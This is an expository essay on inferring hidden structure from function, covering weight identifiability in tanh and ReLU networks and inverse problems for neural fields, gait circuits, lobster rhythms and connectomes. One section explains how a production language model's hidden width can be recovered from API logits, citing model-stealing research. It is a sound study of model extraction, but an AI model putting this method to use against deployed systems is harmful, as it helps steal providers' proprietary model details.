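A network is identifiable if its responses are compatible with only one set of weights, apart from changes to the weights that never affect the output. Reordering the units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, is one such change. Tanh units, whose output follows a smooth S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, allow another. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the signs of a unit's constant and of all its incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. A hidden layer of ten tanh units therefore has 10! × 2¹⁰, or about 3.7 billion, equivalent settings.

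In their review of earlier work, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, cite theorems by Héctor Sussmann and Charles Fefferman that cover such networks. Sussmann's theorem of 1992 concerns a single hidden layer:

f(x) = c₀ + c₁ tanh(a₁·x + b₁) + … + cₙ tanh(aₙ·x + bₙ)

The theorem has three conditions:

- every unit affects the output, so no cᵢ is zero;
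- every unit responds to the input, so no aᵢ is zero;
- no two units have the same aᵢ and bᵢ, or the same values with all signs reversed.

A network that meets these conditions is minimal, meaning that no network of this type with fewer units computes the same function. Every other minimal network that computes the function differs from it only in the order and signs of its units. The third condition is necessary because 3 tanh(x) + 2 tanh(x) and 4 tanh(x) + tanh(x) are the same function. One unit with an outgoing weight of 5 could replace either pair.

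Fefferman's theorem of 1994 covers any number of layers and recovers the architecture as well as the weights. Its proof extends the network's function to complex inputs, where tanh(z) becomes infinite at z = iπ/2 and at every whole multiple of iπ from there. A unit c tanh(ax + b) with one input therefore becomes infinite at

x = −b/a + iπ(k + ½)/a, for every whole number k.

These points form a vertical column. Their spacing, π/|a|, gives the size of a. The position of the column, −b/a, then gives b, and the strength of the infinities, c/a, gives c. If a, b and c all change sign, the spacing, position and strength stay the same, which is the harmless ambiguity described above. In deeper networks, the infinities caused by later layers cluster around those caused by earlier ones, which reveals the order of the layers.

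Fefferman assumed that no weight or constant is zero, that the constants within a layer all differ in size, and that the ratio of the weights from one unit to any two units in the next layer is not a fraction with a small denominator. Randomly chosen weights almost always satisfy these conditions. A convolutional network does not, because its small, shared filters leave many weights at zero and repeat the same constant. The theorem therefore does not cover networks with the symmetry that produces waves and stripes.

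The theorem also requires exact knowledge of the function. In principle, the function's values on any small patch of real inputs determine its values on complex inputs, but even a tiny measurement error can cause large errors in the values calculated for complex inputs.

### How bends expose units

Many modern networks use ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. The abrupt change in slope at zero is easier to detect than an infinity at a complex input. Suppose a network has two inputs, x and y, and one first-layer unit computes max(0, 3x + 4y − 12). The network's output then has a crease along the line 3x + 4y = 12, where the unit switches on. The position and angle of the crease give the unit's weights and constant up to a common factor. The size of this factor doesn't matter, because doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and constant and halving its outgoing weights leaves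 the network's output the same. The factor's sign determines which side of the line the unit is active on, and has to be inferred from the next layer.

The creases of later units are bent. Suppose two first-layer units compute max(0, x) and max(0, y), and a second-layer unit switches on where

max(0, x) + 2 max(0, y) − 2 = 0.

The second-layer crease is the horizontal line y = 1 where x is negative and y is positive, the sloping line x + 2y = 2 where both are positive, and the vertical line x = 2 where only x is positive. It bends at x = 0 and at y = 0, where it meets the creases of the first-layer units. The angles of the bends show that the second weight is twice the first.

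Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, prove that this holds generally. In a fully connected ReLU network, apart from exceptional choices of weights, a unit's crease bends exactly where it meets the crease of a unit in an earlier layer. When two creases cross, the one that bends belongs to the later layer. If neither bends, the units are in the same layer. The complete set of creases therefore reveals the architecture, as well as the weights and constants of the hidden layers up to reordering and scaling, provided that:

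- the network's linear function changes whenever a unit switches on or off;
- the creases of every two connected units cross somewhere.

Rolnick and Körding also show how to find the creases from the network's outputs for chosen inputs. In tests on small networks, including digit classifiers with 784 inputs, they recovered the first layer very accurately. They did the same for most of the second layer in networks with two hidden layers, though sometimes a small fraction of its weights remained unknown. The number of queries needed to recover the first layer grew in proportion to its width. The method fails if the network's owner adds noise to the outputs, and it doesn't cover pooling layers.

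### Weights that no input can reveal

Some weights remained unknown because the network's function doesn't depend on them. Take a network with one input, two first-layer units and one second-layer unit:

h₁ = max(0, x)
h₂ = max(0, −x)
u = max(0, h₂ + v h₁ − 1)

If v, the weight between h₁ and u, is zero or negative, u is zero for every positive x. For negative x, h₁ is zero, so v has no effect. Networks with v = −1 and v = −100 therefore compute the same function.

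Stimulating the units directly could sometimes reveal v. Setting h₁ to 1 and h₂ to 5, a combination that no input produces, makes u equal to max(0, 4 + v), which reveals v if v lies between −4 and 0. Unnatural activity inside a network can therefore reveal connections that cannot be determined even from the network's responses to every input. However, such connections do not affect its response to any input.

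Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, call ambiguities of this kind hidden symmetries, because they go beyond reordering and scaling. The paper also describes other causes, such as a unit that stays off for every input or a later layer that erases distinctions made by earlier ones. In every architecture with at least one hidden layer, random initialization has some chance of producing weights with hidden symmetries.

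Grigsby and colleagues also prove that if no layer is narrower than the input, another such range of weights has no hidden symmetries. In their experiments on randomly initialized networks, the chance that a network had no hidden symmetries fell towards zero as depth increased, and rose towards one as the width and the number of inputs increased together.

Grillo and Montúfar extended the positive result in 2026 to every fully connected ReLU architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer. They proved that each of these architectures has a region of weight settings in which the function determines the weights. The "most" in their title refers to architectures, since the theorem doesn't establish how large that region is or whether training tends to end there.

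They also found that Sussmann's link between minimal and unique networks breaks down for deep ReLU networks. A network can have a whole region of weight settings in which no unit is removable but the weights can still vary without changing its function. However, a network's function can reflect its depth. For most architectures, some region of weights produces functions that no shallower network of any width can compute, except perhaps with specially chosen weights.

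### The hidden width of a language model

A language model's hidden width can be calculated from its outputs by simple algebra. The hidden width is the number of entries, d, in the model's final hidden state h. The model's last step multiplies h by a matrix W with one row for each token in the vocabulary, and the result, Wh, contains a score for every token. Every list of scores is a weighted sum of the d columns of W, so the lists span at most d dimensions, even though the vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens.

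Take a vocabulary of four tokens and a hidden width of 2. If the hidden state is (a, b) and the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1), the scores are a, b, a + b and a − b. Three prompts might give:

| Hidden state | Scores |
|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2, 1, 3, 1 |
| (1, 3) | 1, 3, 4, −2 |
| (0, 5) | 0, 5, 5, −5 |

The third list is twice the second minus the first. Any further list would also be a combination of the first two, so more prompts would never produce more than 2 independent lists. An observer who sees only the scores can conclude that the hidden width is at least 2. It is exactly 2 if the columns of W are independent and the hidden states vary in every direction.

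Many systems return probabilities instead of scores. The logarithm of each token's probability equals its score minus a number that is the same for every token. Subtracting one token's log probability from all the others removes that number, so the argument still holds.

Carlini and colleagues used this property in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) and reported hidden widths of 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage, two older OpenAI models. The same year, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta estimated a width of about 4,096 for GPT-3.5 Turbo in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*.

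The width is much easier to recover than the weights in W. For any invertible matrix A,

Wh = (WA)(A⁻¹h),

so a model with the matrix WA and correspondingly changed hidden states gives the same scores. The scores determine the space that the columns of W span, but not the columns themselves. Unlike a visualization or a universal perturbation, this argument needs no unusual stimulus, since ordinary prompts can produce enough variety.

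### Complete functions and single patterns

Exact recovery needs far more data than a few patterns provide. A digit classifier with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of ten units and ten outputs has 8,070 weights and constants. According to Grillo and Montúfar's theorem, the function can determine only 8,050 independent values, one fewer for each of the 20 hidden units, because each unit's weights can be rescaled without changing the function. If each response supplies ten numbers, recovery requires at least 805 inputs. A universal perturbation for this network has 784 pixels, so it could not determine all the weights even if every pixel carried independent information.

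Many responses can still leave gaps if the size of the network is unknown. Consider three ReLU units with the combined output

max(0, x) − 2 max(0, x − 1) + max(0, x − 2).

This is a triangle that rises from zero at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and returns to zero at x = 2. If none of the investigator's inputs lies between 0 and 2, adding these units to a network doesn't change any of the observed outputs. Tanh units can't be made completely undetectable in this way, but their effect may be too small to measure. At z = 10, tanh(z) differs from its limit of 1 by about four billionths.

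Inferences from symmetry need less data because they determine less about the network. For example, the checkerboard gradient of a blank image is evidence of a stride, but it leaves nearly all the weights undetermined. Inferring the hidden width takes more data than this, but less than recovering all the weights. Establishing a width of 4,096 requires at least 4,096 independent lists of scores, which is far fewer than the number of weights in such a model.

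## When do different wirings produce the same pattern?

We can't infer most of a network from patterns that form near an instability, like the stripes in the cortical theory. The form of these patterns depends on the symmetry of the connections and a few numbers, so networks with very different connections can produce the same pattern.

### Why details drop out near an instability

When the excitability of a neural field with one population of neurons is raised just past the threshold, waves close to one particular length grow slowly, while the others fade. If stripes form in one direction, the state of the whole sheet can soon be described by a single number, the amplitude A in the pattern A cos qx.

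Symmetry restricts how A can change. Shifting the stripes by half a wavelength turns A into −A but leaves the connections as they were, so the same equation must hold for −A. Only odd powers of A can then appear:

dA/dt = LA − gA³ + …

A is small near the threshold, so its higher powers hardly matter. Fluids and reacting chemicals with the same symmetries obey this equation too, and physicists call this universality. The wiring can affect the pattern only through the wavelength and the numbers L and g.

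In simple cases, g doesn't depend on the wiring either. Suppose a neuron with activity a has the output a − a³/3, which levels off equally for small positive and negative activity. The cube of A cos qx contains the term ¾A³ cos qx, so with μ for excitability and W(q) for the Fourier transform of the connections,

dA/dt = A(μW(q) − 1) − ¼μW(q)A³.

At the threshold, μW(q) is 1, so g is ¼ for every connection profile. A wave that initially grows at a rate of 0.04, as in the earlier bell-curve example, settles at an amplitude of about 0.4. For two waves in different directions, the same calculation gives a competition strength h of ½. Because h is twice g, stripes form whatever the profile. An observer could learn where W(q) peaks and how far the peak is above the threshold, but nothing else about W.

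If the output also contains a term in a², the waves generate others at double their frequency and at sums and differences of their frequencies, so g and h also depend on W at those frequencies. But whether stripes or squares form depends only on which of g and h is larger, so seeing stripes gives one inequality between them.

Bressloff and colleagues nevertheless describe their results as sensitive to the details of the lateral connections. Those details matter when they change which kind of mode grows first, for example by favouring even modes over odd ones. An observer can then tell from the pattern which of a few kinds of mode grew first, but many sets of weights fit each kind.

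### Swapping the ranges of excitation and inhibition

Bressloff and colleagues suggest that the reverse of a Mexican hat, with short-range inhibition and long-range excitation, may fit the anatomy better. Two circuits show how both arrangements can produce the same patterns. Each range is the standard deviation of a bell curve:

| Connection | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Excitatory to excitatory | 1 | 1 |
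| Excitatory to inhibitory | Same place only | 2 |
| Inhibitory to excitatory | 2 | Same place only |

The inhibitory neurons have the longest connections in circuit A, and the excitatory neurons have them in circuit B. For a given wave, let R be the strength with which excitatory neurons excite one another, P the strength with which they excite inhibitory neurons, and Q the strength of the inhibition they receive in return. If inhibitory neurons respond with a time constant τ, the wave's growth rates λ are the solutions of

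(λ + 1 − R)(τλ + 1) + PQ = 0.

P and Q appear only as a product, and swapping their ranges doesn't change it. Every wave therefore grows or fades at the same rates in both circuits, so we can't tell from the spacing of the stripes which neurons have the long connections.

Recording the inhibitory neurons could tell the two circuits apart. If inhibition is fast enough for a steady pattern to form, the ripple in inhibitory activity at the threshold is P times the ripple in excitatory activity. P is the same for all wavelengths in circuit A, but in circuit B its value at the preferred wavelength of about 6.5 is 16 per cent of its value for uniform activity.

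### Inferring a circuit from animal gaits

The best example of working back from patterns to a layout comes from animal locomotion. A central pattern generator is a network of neurons in the spinal cord that produces the rhythm of leg movements. Researchers can seldom observe its layout directly. In 1999, Golubitsky, Stewart, Buono and Collins inferred one from the order in which four-legged animals move their legs. They treated the generator as a set of identical cells, each standing for a small circuit, with one cell driving each leg. They also assumed that:

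- one network produces all the gaits and switches between them when quantities such as connection strengths change;
- all four-legged animals share the same layout;
- the network can produce the walk, trot and pace, with the trot and pace independent of each other;
- it produces only simple rhythms of the kinds seen in animals.

A symmetric network of four cells, one for each leg, can't account for the gaits of all four-legged animals. In a walk, the legs move a quarter of a cycle apart, in the order left hind, left fore, right hind, right fore. To produce this rhythm by symmetry, the four cells must form a ring in that order, with the same connections from each cell to the next. In a pace, the two legs on each side move together. Shifting this rhythm one place around the ring pairs each hind leg with the diagonally opposite foreleg, which is a trot. A symmetric four-cell network that can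 pace must therefore be able to trot equally well, but some animals use only one of these two gaits, such as camels, which pace, and squirrels, which trot.

Eight cells avoid this problem. They form a ring of four on each side of the body, with links between the two sides. Two cells in each ring drive the legs on that side, and the other two are hidden. As in the eight-unit ring, the basic rhythms are waves that fit a whole number of cycles into the ring, and the two sides are either in step or half a cycle apart:

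| Delay from one cell to the next | Sides in step | Sides half a cycle apart |
|---|---|---|
| None | Pronk: all four legs together | Pace |
| Half a cycle | Bound: forelegs, then hind legs | Trot |
| A quarter of a cycle | Jump | Walk |

Buono and Golubitsky (2001), in *Models of Central Pattern Generators For Quadruped Locomotion*, proved that this is the simplest network that models the walk, trot and pace. Small changes to its equations that preserve the symmetry leave the delays at exact quarters and halves of a cycle. The inference therefore doesn't require knowing how the cells work or how strong their connections are.

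The network was built to produce three of these gaits, so the test is whether its other predictions hold. One of these was the jump, which was not a standard gait. The forefeet should land together, the hind feet a quarter of a cycle later, and the forefeet again three quarters of a cycle after that. Golubitsky and his co-workers found nearly this timing in a video of a bucking bronco at a Houston rodeo. Descriptions of jumping Norway rats and Asia Minor gerbils also matched.

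For animals with more legs, the leg cells again make up half of each ring, so a whole number of waves around the ring produces a multiple of one half along the body. Drawings of centipedes show roughly 4, 3, 2 and 1½ waves. These counts are a weak test of the prediction, because any number is within a quarter of a multiple of one half.

For two-legged animals, the theory predicts two gaits with the legs half a cycle apart. The gaits would differ in the hidden cells, which might control the timing of different muscles. Human walking and running fit this description. Calf and shin muscles alternate during walking but are active together for much of the running cycle.

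Most of the supporting observations were older than the predictions, and later papers have extended the theory more than they have tested it. Pinto and Golubitsky (2004) found that the two-legged version can produce the run, walk, hop, gallop and skip, but also three types of rhythm that nobody had matched to a known gait. Stewart (2014), in *Symmetry-Breaking in a Rate Model for a Biped Locomotion Central Pattern Generator*, describes a four-cell network that Pinto and Golubitsky studied, with one cell for bending each leg and one for straightening it. Both studies are mathematical and don't locate the cells in a spinal cord.

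The argument against four cells is the strongest part of the inference because it is based on an observed difference between species. The argument against more than eight is weaker because it relies on the assumption that the network produces only simple, natural rhythms.

### Networks with the same possible dynamics

Even the correct symmetry doesn't determine which cells are connected. Suppose that two identical cells, with states x and y, influence each other. In one network, each cell also has a connection to itself. The most general equations are

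with self-connections: dx/dt = h(x, x, y), dy/dt = h(y, y, x)
without them: dx/dt = f(x, y), dy/dt = f(y, x).

Any rule h for cells with self-connections can be replaced by the rule f(x, y) = h(x, x, y) for cells without them, and the behaviour stays the same. Any f can likewise be replaced by an h that doesn't depend on its second argument. For example, a cell that decays at a rate of 1 and excites itself with a strength of 0.4 behaves the same as one that decays at a rate of 0.6 and has no self-connection. Blocking the synapses would reveal the difference, because only the first cell would then decay faster.

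*Linear Equivalence and ODE-equivalence for Coupled Cell Networks* (Dias and Stewart, 2004) proves that two networks allow the same set of equations exactly when they allow the same linear equations, with one number describing each cell. Comparing the linear equations is therefore enough to test whether two wirings are equivalent in this sense, even if the real cells are non-linear.

One of their examples has three cells that feed a fourth through two types of connection. The numbers show how many connections of each type the fourth cell receives:

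| | From cell 1 | From cell 2 | From cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both networks, first type | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| First network, second type | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Second network, second type | 0 | 5 | 3 |

The last row equals five times the row above it minus twice the first row. Any total input possible in one network is therefore possible in the other, if the strengths of the two types are adjusted. The diagrams differ in every connection of the second type, but no observation of the cells' behaviour could distinguish them unless those strengths were known separately.

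Agarwal and Field (*Dynamical Equivalence of Network Architecture for Coupled Dynamical Systems I*) give a procedure for building the cells of one network from those of an equivalent one. Without independent knowledge of the cells, an investigator can at best identify a class of equivalent networks. *Minimal coupled cell networks* looks for a standard representative of each class. All networks in a class allow the same equations, so they share any symmetry those equations must have. For instance, adding a self-connection to every cell in the gait network would not change any of its predictions.

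### Solving for the connections of a neural field

Recording activity everywhere in a neural field over time provides much more data than a single pattern. *Dimensional reduction for the inverse problem of neural field theory* (2009) summarizes a method that Potthast and beim Graben developed for this case. If u(x, t) is the activity at position x and time t, f the output function and τ the time constant, then

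τ ∂u(x, t)/∂t + u(x, t) = ∫ w(x, y) f(u(y, t)) dy.

The investigator knows everything except the weights w, and the equation is linear in them. But the problem is ill-posed, which means a solution may not exist, may not be unique, or may change greatly when the data change slightly. For example, if the activity is a stationary set of stripes, f(u) has the same values at every moment, so each position gives only one equation for all the weights it receives.

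To see why small errors matter, split the activity into independent patterns, each with its own strength m. Calculating the part of the wiring that corresponds to a pattern requires dividing by m, so errors grow when m is small. A common remedy, Tikhonov regularization, replaces 1/m with m/(α + m²), where α is a small number that the investigator chooses:

| Strength of the pattern, m | 1 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
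|---|---|---|---|
| Factor applied to errors, exact solution | 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Factor with α = 0.01 | 0.99 | 5 | 0.1 |

This limits the errors, but it also sets the part of the wiring corresponding to the weakest pattern to almost zero, whatever its true value.

In *Kernel Reconstruction for Delayed Neural Field Equations* (2018), Alswaihli, Potthast and colleagues extend the method to signals that take time to travel. They prove that it recovers only the part of the wiring that the recorded activity used. The problem is especially unstable when the activity is smooth. This affects patterns near a threshold, because they consist of only a few waves.

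In one simulation by Alswaihli and colleagues, the reconstructed connections between 101 points on a circle agreed closely with the true ones, although 50 time steps gave at most 50 equations for the 101 weights at each point. The true connections linked three smooth patches that became active in turn, so the activity probably involved nearly all the wiring. They also assumed that they knew the output function and the delays, and they added no noise in this test.

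The ambiguity is a problem for an anatomist, who needs to know which connections actually exist. The goal of the 2009 paper was to design neural fields that perform logical operations such as binary addition, and any connections that work are good enough for that purpose.

### Similar rhythms from 450,000 circuits

A group of neurons in lobsters produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three types of neuron fire bursts in a fixed order. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) asked how precisely this rhythm determines the circuit that produces it. They simulated three model neurons connected by seven synapses, using five or six versions of each neuron and five or six strengths for each synapse. The strengths ranged from no connection to one strong enough to dominate the receiving neuron. Combining these options in every possible way gave 20,250,000 circuits.

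About 20 per cent of the circuits fired in the right order. Prinz and colleagues compared these with recordings from 99 lobsters, using 15 features such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. In 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 per cent of the total, all 15 features were within the range seen in the animals. These circuits included every combination of model neurons, and six of the seven synapses took every strength from zero to the maximum across them.

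The rhythm tightly constrained only the seventh synapse, from the LP neuron to the PY neurons, and left the others almost free. This synapse was above the third-weakest of its six strengths in only 0.1 per cent of the successful circuits, and it is also weak in real lobsters.

If all 20 million circuits are equally likely beforehand, observing a pyloric rhythm narrows them down by a factor of 45. This gives as much information as the answers to between five and six yes-or-no questions, and identifying a single circuit would take about 24. More precise data narrow the set further, but not to a single circuit. When Prinz and colleagues selected circuits within 10 per cent of one example on all 15 features, they found 207 to 633, depending on the speed of the rhythm. Most synapses in these groups still varied across the full range, although the speed did restrict the choice of pacemaker neuron.

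*Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* suggests one reason why the synapses are so hard to infer. In tests of 100 circuits with similar outputs but different parameters, the rhythm withstood changes in the synapses better than changes in the neurons themselves. When changing a synapse has less effect on the rhythm, the rhythm reveals less about that synapse.

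In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich question whether a database of simulations can show that real animals' circuits vary this much. Their objection matters more for biology than for inferring wiring from a rhythm, because the rhythm alone wouldn't identify the wiring even if all lobsters shared it. But if an investigator knew that only a few of the simulated circuits can develop in real animals, the same recording would be much more informative.

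Trained artificial networks can also have similar activity but different weights. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025), Huang, Singh and colleagues trained 3,400 recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another, on four tasks. More complex tasks made the networks' activity more alike but their weights more different. Similar activity in two trained networks is therefore poor evidence that they have similar weights.

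We can sometimes calculate which combinations of weights the activity determines. *Geometric framework to predict structure from function in neural networks* distinguishes constrained directions in the space of weights from "semiconstrained" ones. For example, if a unit's output is zero whenever its input is negative, we can infer its exact input when it is active, but only that the input is not positive when it is silent. The framework correctly described the spread of weights in about 4,500 recurrent networks trained to produce nearly the same steady activity.

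### False connections in strongly recurrent networks

Investigators often infer connections from correlations between neurons. If A is connected to B and B to C, then A and C will be correlated even without a direct connection. A statistical model can correct for this by asking whether A and C are still correlated once B is taken into account. If the correlation of B with each of the others is r, and that between A and C is s, what remains is

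(s − r²)/(1 − r²).

With a suitable model, s equals r² and the result is zero. Now suppose the real neurons differ slightly from the model, so that s is too high by 0.01. The investigator then infers a false connection between A and C:

| Correlation r | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining correlation between A and C | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Strong recurrent connections magnify the error by raising the correlations. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the error comes from the model rather than from chance. Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* (2020) reports that Das and Fiete found this kind of bias in strongly recurrent networks, where methods typically infer connections that don't exist. A second summary, Fiete Lab's *Circuit inference biased in strongly recurrent networks and a possible solution* (2020), adds that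 the bias persists even when the investigator records every neuron.

Near an instability, a single mode dominates the activity and correlations are strongest. The conditions that produce the clearest patterns are therefore among the worst for inferring individual connections from correlations.

Das and Fiete propose suppressing the network briefly with a simple input and recording the activity just afterwards, while it is still far from its usual state. This could reduce the bias without the need to stimulate many neurons individually. Another option is to infer only statistical properties of the connections, such as how much their strengths vary. A talk listed on World Wide, a site for neuroscience events, describes how correlations between pairs of neurons can reveal such properties even when researchers record only part of the circuit.

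### What a complete wiring diagram leaves open

The same wiring can also produce different patterns. In the earlier bell-curve example, the same connections produced no pattern at an excitability of 2.0 and stripes at 2.2. A connectome, a map of the synapses between neurons, doesn't include properties such as excitability.

In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) tested how well a network's connectome and the activity of some of its neurons predict the activity of the rest. A simulated "teacher" network stood in for a real brain circuit. A "student" network had the teacher's connectome but not the properties of its individual neurons, such as how strongly each responds to its input. The researchers adjusted these properties in the student until it matched the activity of some of the teacher's neurons, then compared the remaining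 neurons. Two of the teachers used fruit fly connectomes, one from a circuit that controls movement in larvae and the other from the circuit that tracks heading in adults.

A few recorded neurons were enough to predict the unrecorded ones well above chance. The number needed depended on how many independent patterns the activity contained, not on the size of the network. The prediction failed without the connectome. According to the abstract of a 2024 talk by Beiran on World Wide, the connectome alone often does not determine the activity of a network that performs a given task.

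Counting the unknowns helps explain these results. A network of 1,000 neurons has a million possible connections. If those connections are known and each neuron has two unknown properties, only 2,000 unknowns remain. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory also identifies which neurons would be most useful to record.

Knowing what a circuit does can replace some recordings. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) combined a connectome with a visual task and predicted how neurons in the fly's visual system respond.

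### Stimulation that separates equivalent wirings

If no connectome is available, weak stimulation can recover information that a fully developed pattern hides. In the bell-curve example, keep the excitability at 2.0, where the blank state is stable, and apply a faint, steady pattern of stripes. The activity settles at the strength of the input divided by 1 − μsW(q), where s is the slope of the output function:

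| Wavelength of the input | 3 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response to an input of strength 1 | 1.3 | 3.5 | 18 | 3.8 | 1.4 |

Each response gives the value of W at one wavelength if the excitability is known, and responses at enough wavelengths determine the whole connection profile. Above the threshold, the wave of length 6.5 would crowd out the others. The method requires a shift-invariant sheet and inputs weak enough to keep the response linear. It also gives only the combined effect of excitation and inhibition, so it can't distinguish circuit A from circuit B unless the experimenter also records the inhibitory neurons.

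For less regular circuits, experimenters can use light to switch chosen neurons on or off (optogenetics). Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues, in *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, found that standard recurrent networks fitted to recordings were poor at predicting the effects of such interventions. Adding some biological constraints improved the predictions. Models that fit ordinary activity equally well can therefore make different predictions about the effects of silencing particular neurons, so experimenters can silence those neurons to choose between the models.
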